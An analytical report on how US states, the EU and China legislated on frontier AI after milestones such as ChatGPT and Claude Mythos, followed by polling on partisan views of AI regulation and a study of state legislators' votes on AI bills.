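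Newsom asked three experts to lead a study. One of them, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had lobbied against SB 1047, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The group's final report (Bommasani and colleagues, 17 June 2025) described rapid progress since the veto. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and Anthropic had added safeguards to one model because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The evidence that AI could help novices make weapons had grown even since the group's March draft. According to the report, developers also needed less computing power than before to reach a given level of performance, which supported Newsom's complaint about size.

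Wiener could add the report's recommendations to a bill he already had, SB 53. The bill dated from 7 January 2025, according to CoinGeek's *Newsom signs landmark AI safety bill into law in California*, and by February its main purpose was to protect whistleblowers at AI companies. On 9 July, 22 days after the report, Wiener announced amendments based on it (Encode AI (2025)). Newsom signed the bill 82 days later, exactly a year after the veto.

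Legislators weakened SB 53 before passing it. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the concessions to opponents. Legislators dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the annual revenue at which a company faces the full set of duties from $100 million to $500 million. Three of the four kinds of incident that companies must report now involve actual harm, so a model that broke out of a test without hurting anyone might not count. Some large technology companies still spent millions on a last effort to stop the bill, according to Industry Insider's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill*.

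Between 2024 and 2025, the evidence of danger grew while the bill became milder. Progress in AI may have made Newsom more willing to sign a bill, but the Office of the Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), credits the expert report and Congress's failure to act, and mentions no particular model or incident.

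### New York copied California's text

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, about three months after its sponsors introduced it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it six months later. New York governors can ask for amendments to bills after the legislature passes them. MultiState (2025) predicted that Newsom's signature on California's SB 53 would make it politically easier for Hochul to sign RAISE.

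Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Hochul first offered to replace the whole bill with wording almost identical to California's SB 53. The sponsors, Andrew Gounardes and Alex Bores, won back a few provisions. Companies must report a serious incident within 72 hours, instead of California's 15 days, and must do so even if they only reasonably believe one has occurred. A new state office will oversee the companies.

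The sponsors lost a ban on releasing unsafe models. They also lost a threshold based on computing cost, which would have covered well-funded startups and Chinese developers with little revenue. Hochul objected that the original bill imposed broad duties without being specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

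Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025, after legislative leaders agreed to rewrite it, and signed the rewritten version in March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki. The duties begin on 1 January 2027, nearly two years after the bill was introduced.

### Illinois added audits

Illinois became the third state with a law on frontier models when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. The act largely follows California's law but makes large developers hire an independent auditor every year, which neither California nor New York requires, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois House passed it 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (MeriTalk).

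Illinois was already considering safety plans and annual outside audits in June 2025, ten months before Anthropic announced Mythos, according to Bommasani and colleagues. Pritzker signed the state's AI bill 90 days after the announcement, and its House sponsor, Daniel Didech, alluded to Mythos at the ceremony (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The law therefore took longer to develop than those 90 days suggest, though Mythos may have helped keep the audits in the Illinois bill after California had dropped them. Both Anthropic and OpenAI supported the bill. TechNet, a trade group, objected that auditors would make subjective judgements without national standards.

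Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a group that helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that an auditor under the Act checks whether a company has followed its own safety plan, and that a company can follow its plan and still release something risky. The Act takes effect in January 2027, but many of its duties begin only in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

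California has moved more slowly on AI audits. *SB 813* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) describes how legislators repeatedly added mandatory audits to AI bills and then removed them. Business groups argued that the auditing profession barely existed and had no common standards.

In September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on assessing AI. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors (CIO Dive), and SB 813 sets up a voluntary system for outside experts to assess AI models (Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). McNerney, who sponsored SB 813, cited that week's news about the dangers of AI, but FastDemocracy's *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* dates the bill to 21 February 2025, 410 days before the Mythos announcement.

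### What makes states quicker?

Democrats controlled the governorship and both chambers in all three states, where a minority could not block a bill the way 41 US senators can. But bills can still fail under single-party control. A Democratic governor vetoed SB 1047, a Democrat's bill. Florida's AI Bill of Rights passed the state Senate by 35 to 2 and then died in the House, although Republicans controlled both chambers.

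Short sessions with fixed deadlines also force legislators to make decisions, but those decisions can be rushed. The Assembly committee considered SB 53 on 11 September 2025, six days after its latest amendments, and warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

Copying another state's wording saves drafting time and makes it easier for a governor to sign a bill, since companies already have to follow the same rules elsewhere. It also helps states answer supporters of a federal override, who often argue that states are creating a patchwork of conflicting laws. California's wording led New York to weaken its bill, bringing it closer to a standard that Newsom had accepted. Illinois then started from the same wording and added to it.

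The main obstacle in California and New York was the governor. Each legislature passed a stronger bill than its governor would accept, and both governors raised objections similar to the industry's.

### The EU already had a bill

The European Commission proposes EU laws, and the elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must agree on the final text. When ChatGPT appeared, the Council was six days from adopting its position on the AI Act. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by their use, banning a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and setting strict rules for "high-risk" ones, such as choosing job applicants. A model that could write poems, sort applicants and give medical advice did not fit well into categories based on use.

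| Text | Provisions on general-purpose models |
|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | None |
| Council position, 6 December 2022 | The Commission would decide later how the high-risk rules should apply to them |
| Parliament position, 14 June 2023 | Developers would assess and reduce risks, register their models and summarise the copyrighted material used in training |
| Final Act, signed 13 June 2024 | All developers document their models, respect copyright and summarise their training data; those with the most powerful models also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft |

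The final Act presumes that a model belongs in the stricter group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of free, open models are exempt from some documentation duties unless their models are in that group.

ChatGPT clearly changed the Act's content, because Parliament wrote its detailed duties for these models only after the release. Its effect on timing is harder to judge. The new duties gave negotiators another issue to settle, and in November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models themselves. They preferred codes of conduct, partly to protect young European developers such as France's Mistral. The dispute nearly ended the talks, but negotiators reached a deal in December, 373 days after ChatGPT's release.

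They also had a deadline unrelated to ChatGPT, the European elections of June 2024. ChatGPT probably made politicians keener to finish but also gave them more to settle first, and no good evidence shows that it shortened the process overall. The Act took a little over three years from proposal to signature, compared with more than four for the EU's data protection law.

Europe's fastest response came under its data protection law, the GDPR. At the end of March 2023, Italy's regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was offline in Italy for about a month. The regulator needed no new law, and neither did the US Federal Communications Commission when it ruled on AI voices in telephone calls.

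#### The 2026 delay

The EU later postponed much of the original Act. The Commission proposed the changes on 19 November 2025, and negotiators reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026, according to White & Case's *EU agrees Digital Omnibus deal to simplify AI rules* (2026). Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council followed on 29 June, 222 days after the proposal. The EU therefore changed the timetable much faster than it had passed the Act.

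Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026 (CADE, *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII*, 2026). The duty to watermark AI-generated content moved by four months, to 2 December 2026, according to Taylor Wessing's *The EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

The Commission's main reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed to comply were late. It had wanted the countdown to compliance to start only when the standards were ready, but Parliament insisted on fixed dates because companies could not plan around an open-ended delay (PPC Land's *EU AI Act gets its first real haircut* (2026)).

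The same package bans AI tools that make fake nude pictures of people without their consent. Legislators added the ban after a scandal over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. A bill to relax the Act therefore became the quickest way to add a prohibition to it. The Mythos announcement, a month before the provisional deal, did not stop the delay, which mostly concerned other kinds of AI. The timetable for the rules on general-purpose models did not change, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026.

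#### Five months to see Mythos

The Commission wanted the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to examine Anthropic's Mythos model. Thirty members of the European Parliament wrote in support in May. Anthropic declined an invitation to discuss the model with members of Parliament, citing short notice. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission would get access, if necessary, once its enforcement powers began in August (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*).

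On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic would let ENISA join Project Glasswing, its programme for trusted organisations. The agreement was only in principle, and ENISA still had no access. The EU first had to set up a secure way to use the model, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. On 12 June, the US government restricted foreign access to Mythos 5. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5 & Mythos 5* treated this as proof that the US could switch off technology that Europe depended on.

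ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by September, five months after Anthropic's first announcement. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that the agency received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release. The Commission's new powers may have helped, but OpenAI had also been more willing than Anthropic to cooperate in the spring, and the American restriction had affected only Anthropic. The Commission has not said whether pressure made the difference.

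### China made rules without passing a law

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft measures on generative AI on 11 April 2023, the day Alibaba presented its rival to ChatGPT. The public had about a month to comment. Seven agencies issued the final version in July, 93 days after the draft, and it took effect on 15 August.

Chinese agencies could move this quickly because they did not need a vote in the legislature. They can issue binding rules under broad existing laws, in this case mainly those on cybersecurity, data and personal information. There is no opposition party to delay them, and companies have little chance of getting a court to strike a rule down.

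The agencies also had recent rules to build on. By March 2022 China required some online services to register their recommendation algorithms. On 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT's release, it adopted rules on "deep synthesis", which covers deepfakes and other AI-generated content. The 2023 measures reused the registration system and its security reviews.

The regulators relaxed the draft in response to objections. It had required AI-generated content to be true and accurate, a standard no language model could meet. In the final version, they instead asked companies to take effective steps to improve accuracy. They also dropped a three-month deadline for retraining a model that had produced banned content, and exempted systems not offered to the public in China. But content must still reflect "core socialist values", and a company whose service could influence public opinion still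 needs a security review, which in practice works much like a licence.

Chinese legislation is slower. The government put a general AI law on its legislative plan in 2023, but its 2025 plan no longer listed one. In October 2025 the legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law to add a short article on AI, which promises support for research and better oversight of risks.

Chinese regulators kept issuing narrower rules. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated content, and in December 2025 the internet regulator published draft rules for chatbots that imitate human companions. Neither set of rules clearly followed a particular advance. The labelling draft dates from September 2024, four months before DeepSeek released R1. The government responded to R1 mainly by promoting AI, for example with an August 2025 plan to spread its use across the economy.

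### Do faster rules demand less?

| Rule | What it requires | Enforcement | Was it loosened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's 2023 measures | Lawful content, and a security review for many public services | Regulators can order changes or suspend a service | Regulators softened the draft |
| EU rules on general-purpose models | Documentation from all developers, plus safety testing of the most powerful models | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | The 2026 delay left their timetable alone |
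| California's SB 53 | A published safety plan, and incident reports within 15 days | Fines of up to $1 million | Legislators cut the audits and larger fines before passing it |
| New York's RAISE Act | A detailed safety plan, and incident reports within 72 hours | Fines and a new oversight office | The governor had it rewritten |
| Illinois's 2026 Act | A safety plan, incident reports within 72 hours and yearly audits | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million | No sign of it by December 2026 |

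China's rules came fastest and are also among the most intrusive, so faster rules are not necessarily less strict. But they mainly restrict what a chatbot may tell the public. They deal much less with whether a model could help someone attack a power grid, which is closer to what the American laws cover.

The American laws mostly make companies write, publish and follow plans. Their fines are small for the companies they cover. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company above the $500 million threshold, although a company could face several. The EU demands more and can impose much larger fines, but its AI Office began enforcement with a team of 36, according to The Next Web.

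### A milestone, or a bill already moving?

Most of these rules were already under way before the event their supporters later cited. European negotiators added a chapter to an existing bill, and Chinese regulators extended rules they had just finished. Wiener incorporated an expert report into a whistleblower bill, and European lawmakers added a ban on fake nudes to a package about deadlines. In each case, the advance or incident changed the content of a measure that would probably have passed in some form anyway.

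An existing bill also limits how legislators can respond to a new problem. The EU still regulates most AI according to how it is used, because that was the Commission's plan in 2021. China treats chatbots largely as a source of public information, because its earlier rules dealt with online content. Having a bill does not guarantee a law either, as Congress showed after ChatGPT's release.

Of the measures compared here, SB 1047 comes closest to having been written from scratch in response to an AI milestone. Wiener announced the first outline 287 days after ChatGPT's release and took another five months to produce a full bill, which the governor then vetoed. California was the slowest of the three systems and also the one where ChatGPT did most to start the process. Kingdon's theory would predict this, since Wiener had to write a proposal and win support for it after ChatGPT had already drawn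 attention to AI.

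## Are voters dividing by party over AI?

In 2026 Democratic voters were more worried about AI than Republican voters and more supportive of regulation, but most Republicans also wanted more regulation. The two groups differed most clearly over whom to trust. Polls often fail to distinguish four questions: whether people worry about AI, like the companies that build it, want rules, and trust the government to make them.

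### The gap depends on the question

Republicans used to be more concerned about AI than Democrats, but the difference had disappeared by June 2025, according to *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025). That month, Pew Research Center asked 5,023 adults whether the growing use of AI made them more concerned than excited. Republican concern had fallen by 9 points since 2023, and Democratic concern had risen by 5.

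More pointed questions produced wide partisan gaps in September 2026. In a poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a joint project of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, Democrats were 22 points more likely than Republicans to say that AI was developing too fast (Labow (2026), *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* found a 24-point gap in the share who thought AI's risks were very serious.

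These questions differ from Pew's, so the parties did not necessarily drift apart after June 2025. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July, shows that the partisan gap varies widely by subject. Democrats were only 5 points more likely than Republicans to expect AI to have a negative effect on the country over ten years. The gap was 16 points for its effect on jobs and 21 for its effect on the environment.

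Republicans and Democrats have clearly diverged in their opinions of AI companies. OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher by May 2026, according to The Washington Times (2026), reporting on the Axios Harris Poll 100. Scores for Nvidia, Meta and X also leaned Republican. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), based on Pew's February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, reports that the partisan gap in confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly also grew from 1 point in 2024 to 12 points. Anthropic, which was in a public dispute with the administration, had only a 1-point gap in the Harris poll. This is consistent with voters judging the companies partly by their relations with Trump, but the poll first included Anthropic in 2026, so there is no earlier figure for comparison.

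In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said in February and March 2026 that the government had done too little to regulate AI. The report quotes one of the center's analysts as saying that the demand for regulation "is not a partisan issue". Majorities of both parties did hold this view, but the difference between them is considerable. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026), from the University of Southern California (USC), found higher shares in both parties among 2,980 adults in October.

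A Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters in May found the smallest gap between the parties on AI rules (Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Respondents said whether regulation should put protecting the public or promoting innovation first, and did not have to judge the government's record. When a poll asks whether the government has done too little, Democrats have a reason to criticise Trump and Republicans have a reason to defend him. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found that majorities of both parties favour government review before advanced models are released (Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*).

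| Answer | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | Pew, June 2025 | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, September 2026 | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| AI's risks are very serious | YouGov, September 2026 | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| Little or no confidence in AI companies | Pew, February 2026 | 65% | 53% | 12 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg, June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% | 22 |
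| Government has done too little to regulate AI | USC, October 2026 | 86% | 68% | 18 |
| Protecting the public comes before innovation | Fox News, May 2026 | 83% | 77% | 6 |
| Government should review advanced models before release | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 76% | 64% | 12 |
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI | Pew, February 2026 | 74% | 61% | 13 |

Between 2024 and 2026, Democrats replaced Republicans as the party with less trust in the government to regulate AI. In 2024, under Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, under Trump, Republican distrust had fallen by 9 points and Democratic distrust had risen by 20. Most of this probably reflects who was president, since nothing about AI itself would push the two parties in opposite directions. Anderson and Bishop also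 report that in March 2025, 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI well, while Democrats were more likely to trust the European Union.

National totals can hide such a swap. In Fox News's polls, confidence in federal regulation barely changed, from 39% in 2023 to 36% in January 2026, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

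### Does opinion move after a milestone?

Pew Research Center has asked its question about concern and excitement over AI six times, and its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) lists the dates and results.

| Survey dates | More concerned | More excited | AI events since the previous survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 18% | – |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 15% | ChatGPT, released 12 days earlier |
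| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 10% | GPT-4, the pause letter, the Altman hearing |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 11% | – |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 10% | DeepSeek's R1 |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 9% | Claude Mythos |

ChatGPT's release had no visible effect on concern about AI within its first three weeks, although the comparison is less exact because Pew changed the question's wording after 2021. Concern then rose by 14 points in under eight months. As with the survey of local officials, the figures don't show how much of the change was due to the release and how much to the warnings that followed it.

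Neither DeepSeek nor Mythos produced a similar jump. But this question would miss some changes, because someone already more concerned than excited in 2023 could become far more frightened and still give the same answer. Although the total held steady, concern among adults under 30 rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*.

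The best test of how Mythos affected public opinion comes from Annenberg, which interviewed the same 1,241 people before and after the announcement. The first interviews ended on 20 March and the second began on 16 June. In between, Anthropic announced the model, Trump signed his order on AI security, and the Commerce Department restricted access to two Anthropic models. The share of Americans who said the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65% to 68%. The 95% confidence interval for the change was −2 to +7 points, so the true change could have been zero or a modest rise. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country fell slightly, also within the margin of error.

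Over the same months, opposition to new data centres in respondents' own areas rose from 49% to 61%, by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans. The survey could therefore detect a large shift, which makes the small change on regulation more informative. Mythos probably did not cause the rise, since a model's hacking skills have little to do with data centres' use of land, water and electricity.

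Comparing 2026 polls with much earlier ones can overstate Mythos's effect on public opinion. By March, a week before the announcement, 55% of Americans already expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year, according to a Quinnipiac University poll reported in Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026).

In September 2026, some AI executives called for a slowdown and six companies signed the White House accord. There seem to be no published polls that used the same questions just before and just after these events. YouGov's poll of 18–21 September described concerns as rising quickly, but it ended before the accord. Pew found in February that 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, and AP-NORC found 64% in late September. The similar figures are weak evidence that opinion was stable, because Pew offered "not sure"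 as an answer and 16% chose it. *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports more worry about AI's speed in Pew's latest survey, which suggests that opinion shifted during the year but does not tie the change to one event.

### Is the divide American?

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated their agreement that AI requires regulation on a seven-point scale. Support for regulation was strong in every country, with the United States among the highest. People who saw AI as a high risk, or who knew more about it, were more supportive. Neither left-right ideology nor trust in government made a significant difference.

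Lundgren and Tallberg also ran a conjoint experiment, in which people chose between pairs of invented policies. The policies' features varied at random, so the researchers could measure how much each feature affected the choice. Each policy favoured either safety or innovation, put either governments or companies in charge, and worked either nationally or internationally. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a policy if it favoured safety, an effect about four times as large as that of each of the other two features. Ideology did not change these preferences either.

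So wanting AI rules does not seem to be a left-wing position in general, which makes it more likely that the American gap comes from party loyalty and from who holds office. But the study cannot settle this, because it tested ideology across all seven countries together and Americans made up only 14% of the sample, so the average could hide a real American effect. Ideology also differs from party, and "left" and "right" mean different things in China and the United States.

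Opposing views can also cancel out in an average. American respondents in the experiment had no clear preference between national and international regulation. In Balara's Fox News poll, voters split 51% to 49% on whether to coordinate AI rules with other countries, but about six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate and about six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act alone.

Lundgren and Tallberg's finding about risk is a reason to expect the party gap to widen. If people support regulation because they see AI as dangerous, and Democrats increasingly see more danger than Republicans do, the two groups' views on regulation could diverge even if ideology has no direct effect.

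### Why the agreement may not last

Many voters have not decided what they think about AI policy. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 16% had no opinion on which party would do a better job on AI, compared with 4% to 6% on each of six other issues. In Annenberg's spring survey, a third of adults were unsure whether the federal government or the states should take the lead on regulation, while 52% chose the federal government and 15% chose the states. Many voters therefore had no settled view for legislators to follow on whether federal rules should override state ones, the main dispute holding up bills in Congress.

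Their opinions are somewhat stable, though. Annenberg measured the correlation between people's answers in the spring and in the summer, where 1 is a perfect relationship and 0 is none. It was 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the country, about the same as the 0.66 for how often people said they used AI. Opposition to data centres was less stable, at 0.55.

A party cue, a signal from leaders about which side to take, could still move many people. In Annenberg's spring survey, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said Kamala Harris, Trump's Democratic opponent in 2024, would have done better than Trump on AI regulation. This 65-point gap was the smallest among the eight issues tested, but far larger than the survey's 24-point gap on whether government had done too little, a question that did not name the two politicians.

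Republicans have received mixed cues from Trump, who opposed a slowdown in AI development but signed a safety accord. If Republican leaders united against a particular bill, some of the voters who favour regulation in general would probably follow them. Those leaders could argue that the bill would hurt the US in its competition with China. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to rate economic growth and competition with countries such as China as important goals of AI policy. Polls that ask about "regulation" without mentioning any drawbacks leave this argument out.

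Question wording has a large effect on survey answers even when people know what they think. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found that many people choose a middle answer when they can, as 37% did in Pew's survey. All five surveys found more negative than positive views, so that direction is reliable, but the size of the margin varies with the wording.

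Question wording also affects which party appears to be ahead on AI. Democrats led 42% to 29% in Quinnipiac's poll of registered voters, published on 29 September. AP-NORC interviewed adults in almost the same week but let them answer "both" or "neither". Only 23% chose the Democrats and 21% the Republicans, while 39% trusted neither party. Half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better on AI. By contrast, when Fox News asked voters in April to choose between the parties, 84% of Republicans picked their own.

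Other September polls disagreed about which party led on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found a significant Democratic lead. Neither party had a secure lead on the issue before the election.

### How much do voters care?

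Only 1% of voters named AI as what drove their vote in November 2026, which put it last among the options, according to Brent Buchanan, founder of the Republican polling firm Cygnal (Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Democrats won both chambers of Congress, but this figure is a good reason not to treat their victory as a mandate on AI.

Earlier polls had made the issue seem much more important. In Balara's Fox News poll, 77% of voters called federal action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent, and Quinnipiac found that 71% preferred candidates who supported stricter AI safeguards. A voter can hold both views and still choose a candidate because of the cost of living. Cygnal's respondents also wanted action after the election, and put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies as industries Democrats should crack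 down on.

Voters did act on data centres near their homes. Mills reports that opponents of data-centre development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests on election day. Opponents had probably already organised in these places, so the results may overstate national opposition. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in these votes. A data centre can affect a resident's electricity bill and view, while a frontier model's dangers are harder to picture. A county official who approves a data centre may therefore have more to fear from voters than a member of Congress who lets a frontier AI bill die in committee.

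## What turns AI into a party issue among lawmakers?

In April 2026 the US Senate Judiciary Committee voted 22 to 0 for a bill to keep AI companions away from children, according to eWeek's *Senate Panel Votes 22-0 to Restrict AI Chatbots for Children* (2026). In 2021, Colorado's legislators divided by party over a law on insurers' use of AI. Majorities of both parties' voters want more AI regulation, but that doesn't explain why lawmakers united on one bill and split on the other.

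*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) studies American state legislatures between 2019 and 2022, when few politicians had a settled position on AI. It describes four "partisan triggers" that can make legislators fall back on party loyalty.

Whether AI becomes a party issue depends partly on how the problem is defined. Both parties have traditional positions on racial bias, but neither has one on software that nobody outside the company can inspect, which is a fairly new problem. The policy tool, meaning what the bill makes people do, can also divide the parties. Requiring employers to tell job applicants that they use AI places little burden on them, but creating a regulator starts an argument about the size of government. Witnesses matter too. Legislators of both parties may listen to a computer scientist, whereas a hearing with business groups on one side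 and civil rights groups on the other resembles many they have sat through before. Finally, a bill may fall into an existing policy area, or subsystem, and inherit its disagreements, as a bill on police software can with those about policing.

AI bills often fit several policy areas, so sponsors can choose the one where a bill will meet the least resistance. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping". The same committee can keep the bill but come to see it as a different kind of subject, whereas taking an issue to another institution changes who handles it.

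Opponents of an AI law can make it a party issue by calling it "woke", which ties it to issues where Republicans already know which side they are on. *Patchwork or Consensus* (Hayden, 2026), a report for the conservative Institute for Family Studies, reports that the White House defended its March 2026 plan to override state AI laws by warning about "woke" laws in Democratic states. One example was New York's RAISE Act, which is about the safety of frontier models, not race or gender.

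### The views of 129 state legislators

In December 2021 Jacobson and colleagues emailed 7,355 state legislators. 129 offices in 44 states took part, a response rate of about 2%. Of these, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. The parties shared some general worries but disagreed about formal regulation and about AI in policing and war.

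| Answer, late 2021 to early 2022 | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support a law on data privacy | 70% | 61% |
| Government should regulate AI formally | 67% | 38% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in policing | 51% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in automating work | 30% | 18% |
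| Risks outweigh benefits in self-driving cars | 28% | 31% |

Most other Republicans wanted the government to monitor companies and offer incentives without formal rules, and 8% would have let companies regulate themselves. Republicans were also about 31 points less likely than Democrats to want the government to build its own AI expertise, and they gave more weight to the views of private companies. On ethical questions, though, both parties ranked academics second among seven groups worth listening to.

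The survey is too small to show that the parties agreed on when to start. It covered roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so a gap of up to about 17 points on that question could be chance, and the survey could easily have missed a real gap of 10 points. People who answer an unexpected email about AI policy may also be unusually interested in it. The 29-point gap over formal regulation is more convincing, partly because the survey of local officials in spring 2022 found a similar gap of 32 points. Both sets of answers predate ChatGPT's release.

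### Five laws in three states

Jacobson and colleagues also studied hearings and votes. They found six state laws from 2019 to 2022 that regulated AI, but left out one from Alabama because its records were hard to get. They grouped the other five into four cases, counting the two Illinois laws as one.

| Law | Problem its supporters stressed | What it does | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Secrecy, after an attempt to stress bias | Opens records on software that assesses defendants before trial | Unanimous |
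| Illinois, 2019 | Privacy and transparency | Makes employers tell applicants if AI will assess their video interviews, and get consent | Support from both parties |
| Illinois, 2021 | Racial bias | Makes some employers report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires | A small group of Republicans opposed |
| Colorado, 2021 | Discrimination | Makes insurers test their own systems and report the results | Party line |
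| Colorado, 2022 | Several risks of facial recognition | Pauses purchases by police and public schools | Some Republican support |

The Idaho bill concerned software that helps courts decide whether to release a defendant before trial. Its Republican sponsor, Chaney, first wanted to require proof that such software was free of bias. At the hearing, another legislator denied that the software was biased. A lawyer for the state's defence attorneys said that cash bail, which the software could help replace, was the real injustice. Chaney and the bill's main outside supporter, Jeff Clayton, then argued mostly for transparency. The committee narrowly approved the bill, legislators removed the bias requirement, and both chambers passed the bill unanimously.

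A civil liberties advocate had also told the committee about a lawsuit over software Idaho used in decisions on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. The testimony made the bill seem as much about government computing as about crime, which is an example of subsystem shopping.

Clayton ran a trade group for bail insurers, which lose business when courts release people without bail. So an industry that AI threatened had helped a Republican regulate the technology. Jacobson and colleagues think such industries can win Republican support for regulation and often lobby better than young AI companies.

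In Illinois, the 2019 bill passed easily because it required only that employers give notice and get consent. One Democrat worried that notice alone would give employers cover to use AI without doing anything about discrimination. Two years later, legislators considered a bill that would make employers report applicants' race and ethnicity if AI alone decided who got an in-person interview. The new bill had no penalties, and one Republican supporter described it as "dipping our toe in the water", but other Republicans saw it as a burden on small businesses. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that the earlier agreement was partly a "pseudo-consensus", in which Democrats saw the 2019 bill as a first step while Republicans hoped to avoid further regulation.

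Colorado's insurance hearings looked like a traditional fight over regulation. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed the insurance bill or wanted major changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified. A year later, six academics supported the facial recognition bill and only two witnesses opposed it, one from a trade group and one from Clearview AI, which sells the technology. The state's association of police chiefs also favoured a pause on purchases. Some Republicans who had loudly opposed the insurance bill voted for the facial recognition bill.

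The two Colorado votes make the most useful comparison, because the same legislature took them about a year apart. The bill that stopped government bodies from buying a product won more Republican votes than the one that asked companies to test themselves, which is evidence against the theory that stricter measures divide the parties. But the problem, the witnesses and the policy area all changed between the votes, so we can't tell which mattered most.

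A simpler explanation is that Republicans may dislike regulating private businesses, as the insurance law did, more than restricting the government, as the facial recognition law did. This would also fit Idaho, but not the 2019 Illinois law, which regulated employers and still won votes from both parties.

### Bills that never became law

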